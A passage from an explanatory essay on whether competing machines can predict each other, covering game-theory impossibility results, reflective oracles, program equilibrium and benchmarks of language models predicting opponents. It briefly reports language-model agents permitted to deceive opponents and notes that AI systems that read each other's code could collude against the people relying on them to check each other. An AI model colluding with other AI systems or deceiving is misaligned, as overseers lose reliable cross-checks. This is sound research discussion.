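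*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects if that happens sooner, and defects from then on. One policy never defects first. If a player believes that its rival uses one of these policies, its best response is also in the set, whatever probabilities it gives them. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some round onward. But if tit for tat is added, the set no longer contains the best response.

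### Why a broader prior doesn't solve the problem

Nachbar gives an example from matching pennies in which both players consider three policies possible: always left, always right and tossing a coin. In the first round, A goes left and B goes right. A now thinks B may always go right, so A switches to right. B thinks A may always go left, so B stays with right. They both go right in the second round, and A wins.

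B has now seen A go left once and right once, which rules out both "always left" and "always right", so B is certain that A is tossing a coin. Against a coin-tosser any move is as good as any other, so B has no reason to change and may go right forever. A also goes right forever and wins every round from the second onward. B keeps estimating a 50% chance that A will go right, when the true figure is 100%. Both players followed Bayes' rule and maximised their expected payoffs, but neither used any of the three policies that the other thought possible.

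The obvious remedy is to add A's actual policy to B's list. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that additions of this kind can't solve the general problem. His theorem is about two players with a finite number of actions, who see each other's moves in a game that repeats forever. For each player there is a set of policies that its rival considers possible. Ideally, these sets would have three properties:

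- **Learnable:** if both players use policies from the sets, their forecasts become accurate in all but a vanishing share of rounds.
- **Consistent:** each player's set contains a policy that is as close as desired to a best response to that player's beliefs, in every situation that the player thinks could arise.
- **Diverse:** for every policy that randomises, the set also includes a deterministic one that picks only actions to which the random policy gives at least some fixed minimum probability. For every deterministic policy in one player's set, the other's set includes versions that copy it, oppose it or translate its moves in any other fixed way, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

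The theorem shows that no beliefs give the sets all three properties if neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the rival does) and both care little enough about future rounds. Under a stronger condition, the same is true however much they care about the future. The condition is that the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself with a fixed action is strictly lower than the lowest payoff a rival could hold it to if the player knew the rival's probabilities in advance. In matching pennies these payoffs are −1 and 0, so the condition holds. In the game of chicken from the first section, both are −1, so the theorem applies only to sufficiently impatient players. The theorem doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is dominant.

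In the proof, every deterministic policy has what Nachbar calls an evil twin, a rival policy that makes it a bad choice for anyone who can predict the rival. In matching pennies, the twin of a deterministic policy for A is B's best response to it. If the sets are diverse, B's set contains this twin, and if they are learnable, A would learn to predict it. A would then know it would lose by continuing with its policy, so the policy can't have been a best response to A's beliefs. This is true of every policy in A's set, so A's best response must lie outside the set. Adding that policy to A's set also adds its evil twin to B's, so the new best response is even more complicated.

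Suppose two machines play matching pennies, and each considers every computer program a possible rival and can learn to predict any of them. Then, for at least one of the machines, no program can play a best response or even come within a certain distance of one.

This doesn't show that two machines must mispredict each other. Nachbar claims only that failure can't be ruled out, and that to both predict and optimise, players must be substantially adapted to each other before play begins. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that the learnability requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not everything a rival might do. With this change, he finds that players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games. His objection seems right for machines that share an interest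 in avoiding a crash, but it offers less hope in pure conflict.

### When payoffs are private

Two machines from different makers are unlikely to know each other's exact payoffs. Foster and Young showed that even slight uncertainty about payoffs can make it impossible for players to predict each other, whatever they initially believe and however they learn.

The theorem starts with a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action some probability, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous range, is added to each payoff. Both players know how these amounts are drawn, but each learns only its own payoffs. They then play the game forever, and their only evidence is the actions they see each other take. Each player always chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff according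 to its forecasts. It can discount future rounds at any rate, as long as later rounds count for less.

If the range is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared difference between its forecast probabilities and the true ones shrinks to zero. In the published version's simpler statement of the result, the forecast probability of some action "differs substantially from the actual probability" a positive fraction of the time.

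The argument is simplest when the players care only about the current round. As in the opening contradiction, both can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises. But a player that maximises its payoff will randomise only if its two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs. Suppose B loses 1 when both go the same way, gains 1.02 when it goes right and A goes left, and gains 0.97 when it goes left and A goes right. If B forecasts that A will go left with probability *x*, it expects 0.97 − 1.97*x* from going left and 2.02*x* − 1 from going right. These are equal only if *x* is 197/399, or about 49.4%. If *x* is even slightly higher, B will always go right.

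After any number of rounds, there are only finitely many possible histories, so B has only finitely many possible forecasts. The probability that one of them exactly matches a number drawn from a continuous range is zero. B will therefore almost never randomise, and neither will A. For players who also care about future rounds, Foster and Young gave a longer proof that good forecasts would require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, and that this again happens only for a set of payoffs with probability zero.

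An outside observer may not notice that two programs are predicting each other wrongly. In fictitious play, each program counts its rival's past moves and responds to the totals. If two programs play matching pennies this way, each will go left about half the time in the long run, as it would in equilibrium. But in typical play each program chooses every move with certainty, while its rival forecasts that move as a coin toss.

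### A formal way out

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question, possibly including questions no program can answer. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Each query tests whether a given program will output 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is less, and may answer at random if it is exactly *p*. The rules also don't fully determine the answer when the program might never produce an output.

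Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a program that queries an oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. The oracle therefore gives each answer at random half the time. This makes the program equally likely to output 1 or 0, so neither answer is a mistake.

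Two machines could play matching pennies by consulting this oracle instead of simulating each other. A asks whether B is more likely than not to go left, and goes left if the answer is yes. B asks the same about A, and goes right if the answer is yes. If A were more likely to go left, B would certainly go right, so A would certainly go right too, which is a contradiction. Assuming that A is less likely to go left, or that B favors either side, leads to a similar contradiction. So the oracle has to answer both questions at random, and each machine goes left half the time, as in the equilibrium.

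Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Their class of policies contains everything that a randomized program with access to such an oracle can compute, including every policy that an ordinary program can carry out. It also includes best responses for players whose priors cover the whole class, as long as a program can approximate those priors from below. Each player can therefore give positive probability to rivals as capable as itself. If the players know which game they are playing and know that the others also use Bayes' rule, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees that they approach an equilibrium.

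This result is compatible with Nachbar's theorem, probably because the class isn't diverse in his sense. Its best responses use the oracle's random answers to break ties, and Leike and colleagues note that deterministic versions are typically outside the class. The result is also compatible with Foster and Young's theorem. There are only countably many programs, even with an oracle, so a prior over them can't give positive probability to a different policy for every payoff in a continuous range.

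Convergence can fail if the players don't know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats left, left, right forever, while the other always goes left. Both could do better, but each has a prior under which deviating would very probably be punished with zero reward forever. Since neither deviates, neither learns that this belief is false. Thompson sampling avoids this problem by having an agent pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. The random choices lead the agent to explore. If all the agents do this, the probability that each one is playing close to a best response approaches one in any computable environment, even if they didn't know the environment at first.

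*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent assigns probabilities to "universes" that include itself, so evidence about its own behaviour can also be evidence about similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among those the agents consider possible, the agents' predictions of each other become consistent and the agents approach a new kind of equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are related to those of others. They then use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition while treating every computable universe as possible.

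These agents can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, because each one takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Let *s* be the probability that the rival makes the same choice. With the payoffs from the first section, the agent expects 3*s* from cooperating and 5 − 4*s* from defecting, so it cooperates if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%. An agent that overestimates how similar it is to a machine from another maker may cooperate with a rival that defects, and get nothing.

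Nobody can build these agents exactly as described, because no program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning a program can produce a series of estimates that converge to its answers. But there is no general way to know when an estimate is close enough to use. Embedded universal agents have the same problem, and their prior also weights every possible universe by the length of the shortest program that describes it, which no program can compute in general. Both constructions show that mutual prediction is logically consistent, but neither is a practical method for a drone that has half a second to turn.

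### What this means for real machines

Real machines don't meet all the conditions of the impossibility theorems either. A program that treats two payoffs as equal when they differ by less than 0.01 can toss a coin without forecasting exactly 49.4%, so Foster and Young's argument no longer applies directly. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players like this. They accept nearly best responses, frequently test their hypotheses about an opponent against its recent actions, and replace any hypothesis that fails.

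Nachbar's later theorem still applies to such players if their tolerance is small enough, even when they randomise. A maker therefore can't prepare a machine for every rival of comparable sophistication just by giving it a broader prior. Any prior has to leave out some policies, and the machine will predict well only if its rival's policy isn't one of them. Makers could make that more likely by testing their machines against each other or agreeing on common rules, but military rivals have reasons to avoid both.

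In pure conflict, a machine can still use a policy that needs no predictions about its rival, such as flipping a fair coin in matching pennies. If Foster and Young's random amounts change each payoff by at most 0.05, this policy loses at most 0.05 per round on average.

The theorems don't establish how large the errors will be in practice. They describe what happens over an unlimited number of rounds, but real machines may meet only once. "A positive fraction of the time" could mean one round in three or one in a million, and only experiments with particular machines can show which is closer.

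## Does it help if each machine can inspect the other's program?

The theorems in the previous section assume that players learn about each other only from the moves they see. A machine could learn much more from a copy of its rival's program. Caspar Oesterheld, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a peaceful example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *49* (2026). A charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities could publish the system's source code, and other organisations' systems could read it before making their own decisions.

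To study such cases, theorists replace the original game with one in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) introduced the term, but the economist R. Preston McAfee had described the central example twenty years earlier.

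### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose two makers submit the same program for the single-round prisoner's dilemma from the first section. The program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both machines cooperate and get 3. If one maker submits anything else, the other maker's machine defects, and the first maker's machine gets at most 1. Neither maker has a reason to change its program, so cooperation is stable even in a single round.

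Tennenholtz extended this to other games. He proved that programs of this kind can make any achievable result stable, as long as every player gets at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the most it can get when everyone else tries to keep its payoff as low as possible.

In chicken, a machine facing a rival that always holds can do no better than yield and lose 1, so its threat point is −1. If both machines run a program that yields to an exact copy and holds against anything else, it is therefore stable for both to yield and get 0. Without access to each other's code, each could gain by holding while the other yields. But a program that always sends A through first is also stable, so the makers still have to settle on the same program. Inspection can't help both sides in matching pennies. Each side's threat point is 0 and one side's gain is the other's loss, so the only stable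 result is an average of 0 each, which they can already get by tossing coins.

Comparing program texts works badly for machines from different makers. As Oesterheld points out on AXRP, one extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Two programs would also defect if they stated the same rule differently, one as "if they match, cooperate; otherwise defect" and the other as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". A maker could add a list of acceptable programs, but would have to know them all in advance.

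In a public tournament around 2014, as Oesterheld recalls, many entrants wrote programs that searched a rival's text for particular words, and the winning program contained those words but defected anyway. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, took part in a later contest for short JavaScript programs, where people could enter up to three programs and bet on the winner. He realised afterwards that he should have written two programs that cooperated only with his third, and bet on the third.

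### Cooperating with a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its rival will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no rival can defect while FairBot cooperates.

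The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Both cooperating seems consistent with their rules, but so does both defecting.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the question. It applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Let P be any statement. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. One might expect a reliable system to be able to prove the statement in quotation marks for every P, but the theorem shows that it can do so only when it can prove P anyway. The argument runs as follows:

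1. Logicians have a standard method for constructing a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true".
2. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Together, these two results give a proof of P.
3. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
4. Line 3 is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
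5. Since L is provable, P follows from line 3.

For two FairBots, let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P were provable, each program could prove that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. The proof system can prove this implication from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P, so both programs find the proofs they search for and cooperate. The same argument doesn't work for defection, because FairBot doesn't act on proofs that its rival will defect.

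The proof depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. But FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and scores 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which must also prove, before cooperating, that its rival would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

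No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) therefore proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that search only for proofs within the limit still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

### Cooperating by simulation

A program can also run its rival's code instead of proving anything about it. Two programs that only simulate each other never finish, as the previous section showed. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a "grounded" program, which has a small chance at each step of stopping and cooperating. Otherwise, it runs the rival's program to see how the rival would act against it, and copies that action. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* shows that the program takes a few lines of Python.

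Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability 0.1. A's program simulates B's with probability 0.9, the simulated B simulates A with probability 0.9, and so on. Each call has one chance in ten of being the last, so there are ten nested calls on average, including the first. The last call returns "cooperate", each earlier call copies it, and both machines get 3. About one chain in 200 has more than 50 calls, which could be a problem for a machine with a deadline.

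Against a rival that always defects, the grounded program copies the defection 90% of the time. The rival gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 on average, instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. If the program cooperates outright with probability *e*, a defector averages 1 + 4*e*, so the rival does better by cooperating as long as *e* is below one half. Lowering *e* to 0.01 would reduce the defector's average payoff to 1.04 but raise the average number of calls to 100.

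Oesterheld compares the grounded program to tit for tat, because both start by cooperating and then copy the rival. The grounded program is also more forgiving than FairBot. Against a rival that defects at random in 5% of encounters, it usually cooperates, because its simulation usually shows the rival cooperating. The rival's average payoff is about 2.96. FairBot can't prove that this rival will cooperate, so it always defects, and the rival's average payoff is 0.05.

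Makers don't have to agree on a method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot and the grounded program cooperate with each other. If FairBot could prove that the grounded program would cooperate, FairBot would cooperate, and the grounded program would copy it. So the grounded program cooperates if its cooperation is provable, and by Löb's theorem it follows that its cooperation is provable. PrudentBot also cooperates with the grounded program if its second condition is relaxed slightly, which is necessary because the grounded program sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects.

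The table shows how much each program gets on average in the prisoner's dilemma against three kinds of rival:

| Program | Same rule, written differently | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Grounded program | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

Simulation becomes harder with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if each program simulates two others, every simulation can start two more. If each simulation has a 0.1 chance of stopping, it starts 1.8 new ones on average, which leads to an average of about 357 at the tenth layer. Researchers have since found versions that do stop.

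### Language models as readers and writers of code

A language model can read a program and estimate what it will do without running it or proving anything about it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as "approximate interpreters" in this way.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models understand such programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). They took the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. A model had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a rival that always cooperates. They ran the code to get the correct answers. In one version of the test, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so that a model couldn't recognise a strategy such as tit for tat by its name.

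| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, step-by-step reasoning | Meaningless names, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40% | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 80% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 85% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 86% | 82% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering, was right about 88% of strategies with the original code and 84% with meaningless names. The models were less accurate on strategies that make random choices. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the task was much simpler than predicting a rival in a confrontation, because the strategy's opponent always did the same thing.

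In a second experiment, agents running on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote their own programs. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponents, and a third group could deceive when it helped. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds against each other. The programs could read each other's code during play, and each agent could also study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one.

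The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point by taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when its opponent takes a coin of that colour. All three types of agent generally earned the most against the non-deceptive type, but exploited it only moderately. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents.

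GPT-4o classified the programs and judged that only 9.9% of those written after the first stage were unrelated to the opponent's previous program. But after the first stage, the programs made much less use of the opponent's code during play. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents found that simple variants of tit for tat, which respond only to past moves, worked nearly as well as anything else. This suggests that access to code is most valuable in a first encounter, before there are any moves to learn from.

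Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types became more common. Plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either non-deceptive or deceptive agents was stable. Because every agent used Kimi K2, these results don't show how well agents would read programs written by a different model.

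A rival may also reveal only part of its program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a set of probabilities for what the other might be. In practice, these probabilities might come from sending a rival's system test questions or knowing its model family. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, more information about the other program increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged in an evolving population.

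### Why inspection may not work

It may be impossible to prove anything useful about the behaviour of a large neural network. A machine can still run a rival's network, but it must supply the inputs the network will receive in the encounter, including what the rival's sensors will detect. For grounded simulation, the rival's network must also be able to take another program as input, and there is no obvious reason to build that ability into a network that steers a drone.

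Cooper and colleagues mention that the programs could also be prompts that people write for language models. A rival could read a prompt easily, but would still have to predict how the model would respond to it.

A maker could also show one program and run another. Suppose B's maker displays FairBot, but with probability *d* is running a program that always defects. If A also runs FairBot, it gets an average of 3(1 − *d*). If A always defects instead, it gets 1 in either case, so running FairBot is better only if *d* is below two thirds. In chicken, if B's program appears to yield, A needs to be more than 90% sure that B is actually running that program before it holds its course.

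Tennenholtz avoids this difficulty by assuming that both makers hand their programs to a shared computer, which runs them. Two armed machines in the field could not use this arrangement, though an auction house could. Even an honest inspection can become useless if the program is updated afterward.

Openness can also put a machine at a disadvantage. In matching pennies, a maker can safely reveal a program that chooses by tossing a coin, but not a deterministic one. A weapon's code may reveal weaknesses in its sensors or communications, even if its strategy is sound.

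Cooperation between machines may not be what their owners want, either. Duclaux and colleagues note that developers often rely on AI systems to check or challenge each other. Systems that can read each other well enough to cooperate may also be able to collude against the people relying on those checks.

### The race to commit first

In chicken, as the first section showed, a machine gains by holding if its rival is sure to foresee this and yield. B's maker can therefore submit a program that always holds and let A read it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this gives each side a reason to commit as early as possible. But if both makers submit programs that always hold, both machines lose 10.

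His argument is about agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. Such an agent will threaten a rival that is likely to give in, and will usually give in to a credible threat itself unless it cares enough about its reputation. B commits first if it commits without waiting to learn what A will do, and A knows about that commitment when it chooses, even if B's commitment doesn't come earlier in time.

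Commitments can clash even when both sides intend only to defend themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands, but define fairness differently. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 radio channels, and neither gets any unless they agree. A could use all 100, but B could use only 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A insists on 67 and B on 50, their demands add up to 117. Each system will then judge the other's demand unfair and punish it.

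Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI might fail to see this coming and choose a better commitment, because the pressure to commit early may lead it to act before it has thought the matter through. Damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but he thinks AI systems might be different because they could bind themselves by changing their own code, and some might be harder to retaliate against or care less about their reputations. He hopes that a system foolish enough to rush into such commitments would make too many other mistakes to be dangerous, but he wouldn't rely on it. He also isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

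Programs that read each other could remove some of the reward for committing first. Suppose A's program yields if B's program would yield to it, and otherwise holds. If B's maker knows this before choosing a program, the maker has no reason to choose one that always holds, because both machines would then hold and crash.

A's conditional program is risky because some rivals may already be committed to holding. Suppose a fraction *h* of rivals always hold, and the rest hold only against a program that always yields. A program that always yields then loses 1 in every encounter. A's conditional program loses 10 against the committed rivals and nothing against the others, so its average loss is 10*h*. It does better than always yielding only if fewer than one rival in ten is committed.

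Makers could also agree on a waiting period, in which each side announces its commitment but can withdraw it after seeing the other's. If both announced programs that always hold, they could still avoid a crash. But each might refuse to withdraw, hoping the other will do so first, and military rivals may have nobody to enforce the waiting period.

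## How accurately do language models predict an opponent?

A machine that can't obtain its rival's program has to predict the rival from its behaviour. Language models are the easiest machines to test on this. Some tests measure whether a model wins more than half its rounds, others whether it forecasts the rival's next move accurately, and others whether it works out what the rival expects it to do. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In matching pennies, a player that wins by matching its rival should choose left if it expects the rival to go left, whether it puts the chance at 51% or 99%, so it can win with a poor forecast. It can also forecast well by spotting a simple habit, without working out what the rival expects.

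### Hide-and-seek against programs

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measured winning, forecasting and belief tracking separately. Their hide-and-seek game is the same as matching pennies. Each round is worth 1 point, and the seeker wins when both players make the same choice. Each live test had 20 matches of 50 rounds, and a player that chooses by coin toss wins half its rounds on average.

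The rivals were programs with known rules. One of the simplest repeats its last action after a win and switches after a loss. The most demanding one in the main tests was a level-2 version of the k-ToM programs described earlier, which models a rival that is itself learning.

Xie and colleagues could score forecasts exactly because the model's opponents were programs. They could look up the true probability of a program's next move, and also the probability that the program gave to the model's next move. With a human opponent, they would have seen only the move. If a program had a 60% chance of going left, a forecast of 60% was perfect even if the program went right.

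The share of rounds that some of the models won shows how much the rival mattered:

| Model and role | Against the win-stay, lose-switch program | Against the level-2 program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 with reasoning, hider | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, hider | 80% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning, seeker | 88% | 51% |

All three exploited the simple habit, but did about as well as chance against the program that modelled them. The Qwen model had learned by trial and error from recorded matches against programs like these. Against a different language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it won only 41% of rounds as seeker and about a third as hider.

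Larger models and more reasoning did not reliably help. Against the level-2 program, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 won 45% of rounds as seeker and 39% as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version won 37% and 34%. GPT-OSS-20B won between 47% and 48% as hider at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Choosing by coin flip would have won more often than any of these models did. But Qwen2.5 is an old model family, and Xie and colleagues did not test the effects of size and effort on GPT-5.4.

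### Winning without predicting

Making a model predict its rival before it moves has had mixed results. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a strategy estimate, a prediction and a best reply before each move, it gained 9 points per match as hider against the level-2 program. As seeker it gained 1.7, which could be chance. Given the same request, Qwen2.5-32B scored around 30 points per match lower against the win-stay, lose-switch program.

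One reason may be that a model can write a prediction and then fail to act on it. In a separate set of matches, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B named the correct reply to its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions as seeker, compared with 959 as hider.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found that asking a model to predict its opponent can help even when the predictions are bad. Their models played an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, against a program that chose whether to inspect. The program took into account how the employee would react to its choices.

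| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 | Above chance |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 | At chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 | Below chance |

People averaged 0.55. Under the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5%, which made them easy to predict. When they had to predict first, they chose to work in 40% and 47% of rounds. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the models becoming harder to predict.

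### Using a belief is easier than inferring one

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4's predictions directly by showing it recorded ten-round matches, so that its answers could not affect what happened next. They asked the model for the probability of the program's next move and, in some tests, for the program's belief, meaning the probability the program gave to the other player's next move.

In 24 of these matches, GPT-5.4's reports of the program's belief were off by about 16 percentage points (the square root of the average squared error). Always answering 50% would have been off by only 11 points, though that guess was hard to beat because the programs' beliefs were seldom far from 50%. GPT-5.4 still missed information that the matches contained. Its forecasts of the next move were off by about 24 points, while a predictor trained specifically for this game was off by 14 on the same observations.

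Xie and colleagues then supplied the missing information. For 54 decisions from six recorded matches, they gave GPT-5.4 either its own earlier report of the program's belief or the true belief, and asked it to choose an action:

| Belief supplied | Agreement with the best action | Typical error in forecasting the next move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4's own report | 36 of 54 (66.7%) | 21 points |
| The true belief | 52 of 54 (96.3%) | 12 points |

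The seeker's true belief almost determines the hider's best move. If a seeking program thinks the hider has a 70% chance of going left, the seeker will probably go left, so the hider should go right. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule like this would be enough to use the information. Still, the content of the beliefs mattered, because beliefs taken from other matches led to worse choices than the true ones.

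GPT-5.4 could also do the underlying calculation. Given a program's exact rules and starting state, it updated the state round by round and produced a move probability within 0.001 of the true one in all 52 rounds it completed, out of 54. It was bad at working out from the moves alone which program it faced and what that program's current state was. In a confrontation, a rival's maker will not supply either piece of information.

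Training narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast a program's move probabilities when given the program's type and settings, and its typical error was 11 points. Without those details, the error rose to 23 points. Further training, with the details left out of half the examples, reduced the error without them to 18 points but made forecasts of the simplest k-ToM program worse.

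Fifty-four decisions from six matches are a small sample, and all the results come from one game with two actions. GPT-5.4 played the live matches with its reasoning switched off, but had it on for the tests on recorded matches. The study did not include the more capable models OpenAI has released since.

### Matching the rival's depth

Results from rock-paper-scissors are more encouraging. Sohail and colleagues had GPT-5 play 40 rounds at a time against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 outscored people against all three, and its score rose with the program's level, while people's scores fell. Its choices fitted a player reasoning one level above each program, which is the right level. However, Sohail and colleagues inferred this by fitting a mathematical model to GPT-5's moves, and never asked it for forecasts. The result therefore shows that GPT-5 can beat an adaptive rival,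 but not how accurately it predicts one.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games in which a single move reveals how deeply a player has reasoned. Many games don't reveal this. In matching pennies, for example, a level-4 player makes the same move as a level-0 player. If a game is well known, a model may also have read the published answers during training.

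In one game, each of two players asks for a whole number of points from 50 to 70 and receives it. A player also gets a bonus of 24 points for asking for exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 for asking for exactly 1 less. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and asks for 70. A level-1 player asks for 68 and expects 92, a level-2 player asks for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. The other games were an auction in which both sides pay their bids, a bargaining game, and a game for five players in a ring.

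The four models that played were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one condition, the prompt described the rival's depth. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the rival's past moves, which included some random variation. The table shows how often the models played exactly one level above the rival in the version with the least variation, as a range from the lowest model to the highest.

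| Game | Depth described | Depth inferred from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for points | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Bargaining | 49–88% | under 3% |
| Ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Given a description of the rival, three of the models usually reasoned to the right depth, although Gemma 4 tended to make mistakes against rivals at levels 8 and 9. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game because it often stopped one level short, though its individual steps were correct. In two games it did much better when it predicted from past moves instead, rising from 49% to 81% in the game of asking for points and from 41% to 61% in the ring game.

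The scoring, rather than a failure to read the rival, probably explains a good part of the collapse in the auction and the bargaining game. Zhang and Sarkar counted a move as correct if it was the best reply to a rival that never varied, but the rival in the records did vary. In the auction, the prize is worth 12 and a tie pays 6. A level-3 rival's standard bid is 3, so the "correct" bid is 4. But under the formula that generated the records, the rival bids 3 only 63% of the time and usually bids higher otherwise, so bidding 5 earns more on average (5.9) than bidding 4 (5.0).

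The difference is larger in the bargaining game, where two players divide 20 points. If their demands add up to more than 20, the player who demanded less gets 80% of that demand and the other gets nothing. A level-3 rival's standard demand is 17, so the "correct" reply is 16. But the rival demands 17 only 44% of the time and usually asks for less otherwise, so demanding 16 earns 5.7 points on average, while demanding 13 earns 9.4. A model that read the records well and replied sensibly would be marked wrong in both games. The models' scores fit this explanation. In the auction, 78% to 90% of their bids were within one level of the official answer, as expected if they were bidding slightly higher.

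The same problem affects another apparent error. Against a level-9 rival in the first game, the models almost always identified 52 as the rival's usual request, yet they asked for 70 instead of 50 in 64 of 80 trials. The rival asks for 52 about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68 on average, which is less than the guaranteed 70 from asking for 70.

The points game is the fairest test of inference because the rival rarely varied at most levels. At those levels, the models found the right depth at least 80% of the time. These rivals had a fixed depth and did not react to the model. In hide-and-seek, the program's belief changed after every round, and inference was much less reliable. A confrontation between two learning machines would be more like hide-and-seek.

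### Guessing what other machines will guess

In these tests, programs played the rival. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) studied what language models assume about each other, using a version of the number-guessing game described earlier. Players guess a number from 0 to 100, and the target is two thirds of the average guess. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

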